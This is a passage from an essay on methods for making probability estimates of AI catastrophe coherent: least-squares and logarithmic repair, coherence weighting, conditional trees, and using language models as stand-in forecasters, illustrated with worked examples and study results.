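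A fixed list of categories has another drawback, partition dependence, which pulls estimates towards equal shares. Five of the six lines above are catastrophes, so equal shares would put the total chance of catastrophe at 83%. The person in the earlier example, who believed the chance was 2% but answered about 7% to a yes-or-no question, would give answers for these five lines that add up to about 10%. In this case the form guarantees coherent answers but makes them less accurate.

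Asking for the total first, then for each route's share of it, should reduce the problem. The number of routes could still distort the shares, but not the total.

### Adjusting the answers afterwards

Suppose someone gives 10% and 15% to two mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe and 20% to the total, and no other routes exist. The routes sum to 25%, 5 points more than the total. Osherson and Vardi proposed replacing such figures with the coherent set that requires the smallest sum of squared changes. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues developed a way to approximate that set in seconds for more than a thousand forecasts, described in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*.

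In this example, each of the three estimates moves by a third of the 5 points. The estimates for the routes fall to 8.3% and 13.3%, and the total rises to 21.7%. An analyst who trusts the total more than the routes can give its squared change more weight. If that weight is four times as large as the weight on each route, the total moves only a quarter as far as each route.

| | Stated | Equal trust | Total counts four times | Total fixed | Routes fixed |
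|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10% | 8.3% | 7.8% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Route B | 15% | 13.3% | 12.8% | 12.5% | 15% |
| Total | 20% | 21.7% | 20.6% | 20% | 25% |

Unequal weights make sense when more people have answered one question than another. The method of Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues gives an average of four people's answers four times the weight of one person's answer. Without such a difference in numbers, it isn't obvious which figures deserve more trust. When the Stanford students judged causes of death, the sum of their parts was closer to the truth than their direct answer for the whole, so adjusting the parts to match that answer would have made their sum less accurate.

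The correction also has to use the right rule. If routes can overlap, their probabilities may correctly sum to more than the total, and forcing them to match it would make good answers worse. The subset rule still applies, so the method can correct the ESPAI answers about loss of control. Pooling the 2023 answers to the two questions gives a mean of 17.3% for both. Those figures are coherent, but they leave no chance that AI causes extinction without a loss of control, and probably few respondents believe that.

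### What the repair guarantees

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, penalises each forecast by the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe, which makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that for any such rule and any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a lower penalty however events turn out. No other set is guaranteed a lower penalty than a coherent one.

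For the Brier score, the least-squares repair always finds a better set. These are the penalties for the example above, with equal trust in all three numbers:

| What happens | Penalty as stated | Penalty after repair |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.0725 | 0.0717 |
| Catastrophe by route A | 1.4725 | 1.4717 |
| Catastrophe by route B | 1.3725 | 1.3717 |

Correction is certain to reduce the penalty, but only by about 1% if there is no catastrophe and by less than 0.1% if there is one.

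The guarantee also applies to the three numbers together, not to each one separately. If no catastrophe happens, the repair will have made the total less accurate by raising it from 20% to 21.7%.

Least squares is especially awkward for small risks, because it takes the same number of percentage points off large and small estimates. Ord's eleven estimates sum to 19.0%, but his stated total is 16.7%. If we treat his risks as mutually exclusive, the closest coherent set takes 0.4 points off each of the four largest and adds 0.4 points to the total. The other seven, including nuclear war and climate change, become exactly zero.

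The theorem also covers other scoring rules, some of which are better suited to rare events. A logarithmic rule, for example, gives an unlimited penalty to someone who puts 0% on an event that happens. The corresponding repair lowers the odds of each of Ord's risks by about 7% and raises the total to 17.7%. Nuclear war falls from 0.1% to 0.093%, whereas the earlier repair, though also coherent, rules it out.

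### How much repair has helped in practice

Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues tested their method on five existing datasets, in which people had forecast events whose outcomes were later known. Each person forecast ten simple events and 24 combinations of two events, such as both or at least one happening. The penalties below are averages per forecast.

| Subject | People | As stated | After repair | Reduction |
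|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 12% |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 9% |
| Basketball, first game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 14% |
| Basketball, second game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 9% |
| Houston property and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 19% |

These improvements are much larger than in the example with two routes, presumably because the original answers were much less coherent. But answering 50% to every question is also coherent, and it gets a penalty of 0.25. On share prices and on Houston property and pollution, the average participant's penalty was higher than that even after the repair.

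In all five datasets, the repair also widened the gap between the average probability people gave to events that happened and to events that didn't. For share prices, the gap grew from 6 points to 11. The theorem doesn't guarantee a wider gap, so this is better evidence that the repair brings out real knowledge.

*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* presents a method for combining forecasts from panels whose members skip questions, as they did in the Delphi study of 24 AI risks. Skipping can make the averages inconsistent even when each person's estimates are consistent. In an example from Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, the two people who judge a single event give it 20% and 0%, while the two who judge whether that event and another will both happen give 40% and 0%. The averages are 10% for the single event and 20% for both events, which is impossible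 because two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all.

An experiment with 50 UK intelligence analysts found a larger benefit from repair. The analysts read about a detained man in a fictional region, along with statistics on its four tribes, and gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe. Their answers should have summed to 100%, but the average sum was 154% in one group and 177% in a group that used a standard intelligence technique for comparing hypotheses. Repairing each analyst's answers cut the average error from 23 points to 15, a 35% reduction. Averaging the repaired answers across all analysts cut it to 9 points.

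However, the same repair reduced the average error of randomly generated answers by about the same proportion, from 33 points to 21. Much of the benefit for individual analysts may therefore have come from scaling down answers that were too high. The correct probabilities were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, so ignoring the evidence and answering 25% for every tribe would have given an average error of 13.5 points, slightly less than the analysts' average error after repair. The averaged answers were more accurate than that, so the analysts as a group had learned something from the evidence.

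### Giving coherent people more weight

Researchers can also give more weight to people whose answers needed little correction. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) both corrected and weighted answers, which improved on a simple average by up to 30%.

The participants were 58 psychology students who judged sets of related statements, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed the data to find out how much the weighting contributed on its own. In the best case, the weighting reduced the average error of the repaired answers by 21.4%.

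Weighting worked better when related statements were far apart in the questionnaire than when they were consecutive. Collins and colleagues suggest that people who know that Armstrong was the first person on the moon will answer consistently either way, while people who are guessing will find consistency harder once they have forgotten their earlier answers. Showing respondents the total their answers imply would therefore make coherence a weaker sign of knowledge.

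People who know nothing about a question can also give coherent estimates. Collins and colleagues reanalysed another set of experiments, in which 2,858 people estimated probabilities about two species of turtle from statistics they were given. Giving more weight to more coherent participants reduced the average error by up to 38%, but very heavy weighting worked less well in large groups. Four participants had answered 50% to every question. Their answers happened to be coherent but were about 25 percentage points off, and heavy weighting sometimes gave them a large influence on the result. Among the intelligence analysts, weighting by coherence did slightly worse than a simple average.

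There is some evidence that coherent people are better forecasters in general. Collins and colleagues cite research in which superforecasters were more coherent than other forecasters, though some earlier, smaller studies had found no consistent relationship. But in the students' data, coherence on other topics predicted accuracy much less well than coherence on the same topic. A quiz on unrelated subjects may therefore do little to identify whose AI forecasts deserve more weight.

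### Would this work for AI catastrophe?

The students who knew about the moon landing gave coherent answers because they knew the facts. Nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, so coherent answers about it must come from something else, such as care with numbers or a simple view of the problem. Someone who is sure that loss of control is the only danger has very little to reconcile, while someone who takes five routes seriously has to make at least six figures fit together and is more likely to make a mistake. Weighting by coherence could therefore favour the first person even if the second understands the risks better.

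Researchers can discover this kind of mistake on general-knowledge questions by checking the answers, but for extinction by 2100 they would have to wait decades. Until then, someone whose answers are coherent but badly wrong would receive full weight.

Making estimates consistent can't correct an error that affects all of them. If every figure is ten times too high, the closest consistent set will be far too high as well. The corrections are also small compared with the disagreements between forecasters. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the experts' median for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters' median, and the rules of probability can't show which was closer to the truth.

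In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose training forecasters in simulated worlds, where they can practise judging probabilities below 1%. Researchers would know the true probabilities in such a world, so they could also test whether repair and weighting help with rare events. Success would be encouraging, but it might not carry over to AI forecasts, because designers understand the rules of their simulation and nobody understands the future of AI that well.

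### Linking the total to earlier events

A *conditional tree* connects the probability of a distant catastrophe to events that people can observe sooner. Forecasters estimate the probability of an earlier event, then the probability of catastrophe if that event happens and if it doesn't. These two branches can't overlap and together cover every future, so the tree avoids the main difficulties with lists of routes.

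Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI causes large-scale deaths by 2050. They put extinction from AI by 2100 at 10% if that happens and 1% if it doesn't. Their total should be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%. If they answered 5% when asked directly, at least one of their four numbers needs to change.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for earlier events that would change people's minds about the risk of human extinction from AI. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and wrote 75 questions based on their suggestions. Eight forecasters then estimated the probability of each event and how it would affect their forecast of extinction by 2100. The researchers scored how informative each question was by the expected change in belief, so a shocking but very unlikely event could get a low score.

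Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. The most informative question, about whether AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, had only 6.3% of the maximum possible value, so learning the answer would be expected to leave most of the uncertainty about extinction unresolved.

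The experts' published tree can't show whether their estimates were coherent. Different experts answered different questions, so McCaslin and colleagues calculated the conditional probabilities by scaling the whole group's average estimate of 17%. A test of coherence would compare each expert's direct estimate with the total implied by their own branches.

Trees also grow quickly as events are added. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible combinations, and nobody could give a sensible probability of extinction for each one. Bayesian networks need fewer estimates because they specify which events directly affect which others. But Jackson and colleagues note that it is hard to get well-calibrated estimates for these networks from experts.

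Conditional trees allow one check long before 2100. If someone says that a certain disaster would raise their estimate from 2.8% to 10%, researchers can ask for a new estimate if that disaster happens. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this as questions begin to resolve in 2030. A forecaster whose estimate stayed near 3% after the disaster would need to explain why, though other news might have offset the disaster's effect.

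### Language models as stand-in experts

The interviews and question writing took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do some of it. Researchers could also ask models for the forecasts themselves. A model can answer each question in a separate conversation where it can't see its previous answers, which is difficult to arrange with people. Researchers could ask one model for the probability of each route, of catastrophe by any route, and of no catastrophe, repeating each question hundreds of times in different words. They could then give later models the same test.

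Kauk compared language models with AI researchers only on the general extinction question, so the comparison can't show whether a model's estimates for single routes are consistent with its total.

Even perfectly coherent answers from a model would be weak evidence that its estimates are accurate, because it may have applied the rules of probability to a bad starting figure. It may also be repeating published survey results from its training data. A model that gives 5% for extinction from AI and 10% for extinction from loss of control might be repeating the ESPAI medians, and its inconsistency would then reveal little about its own judgement.
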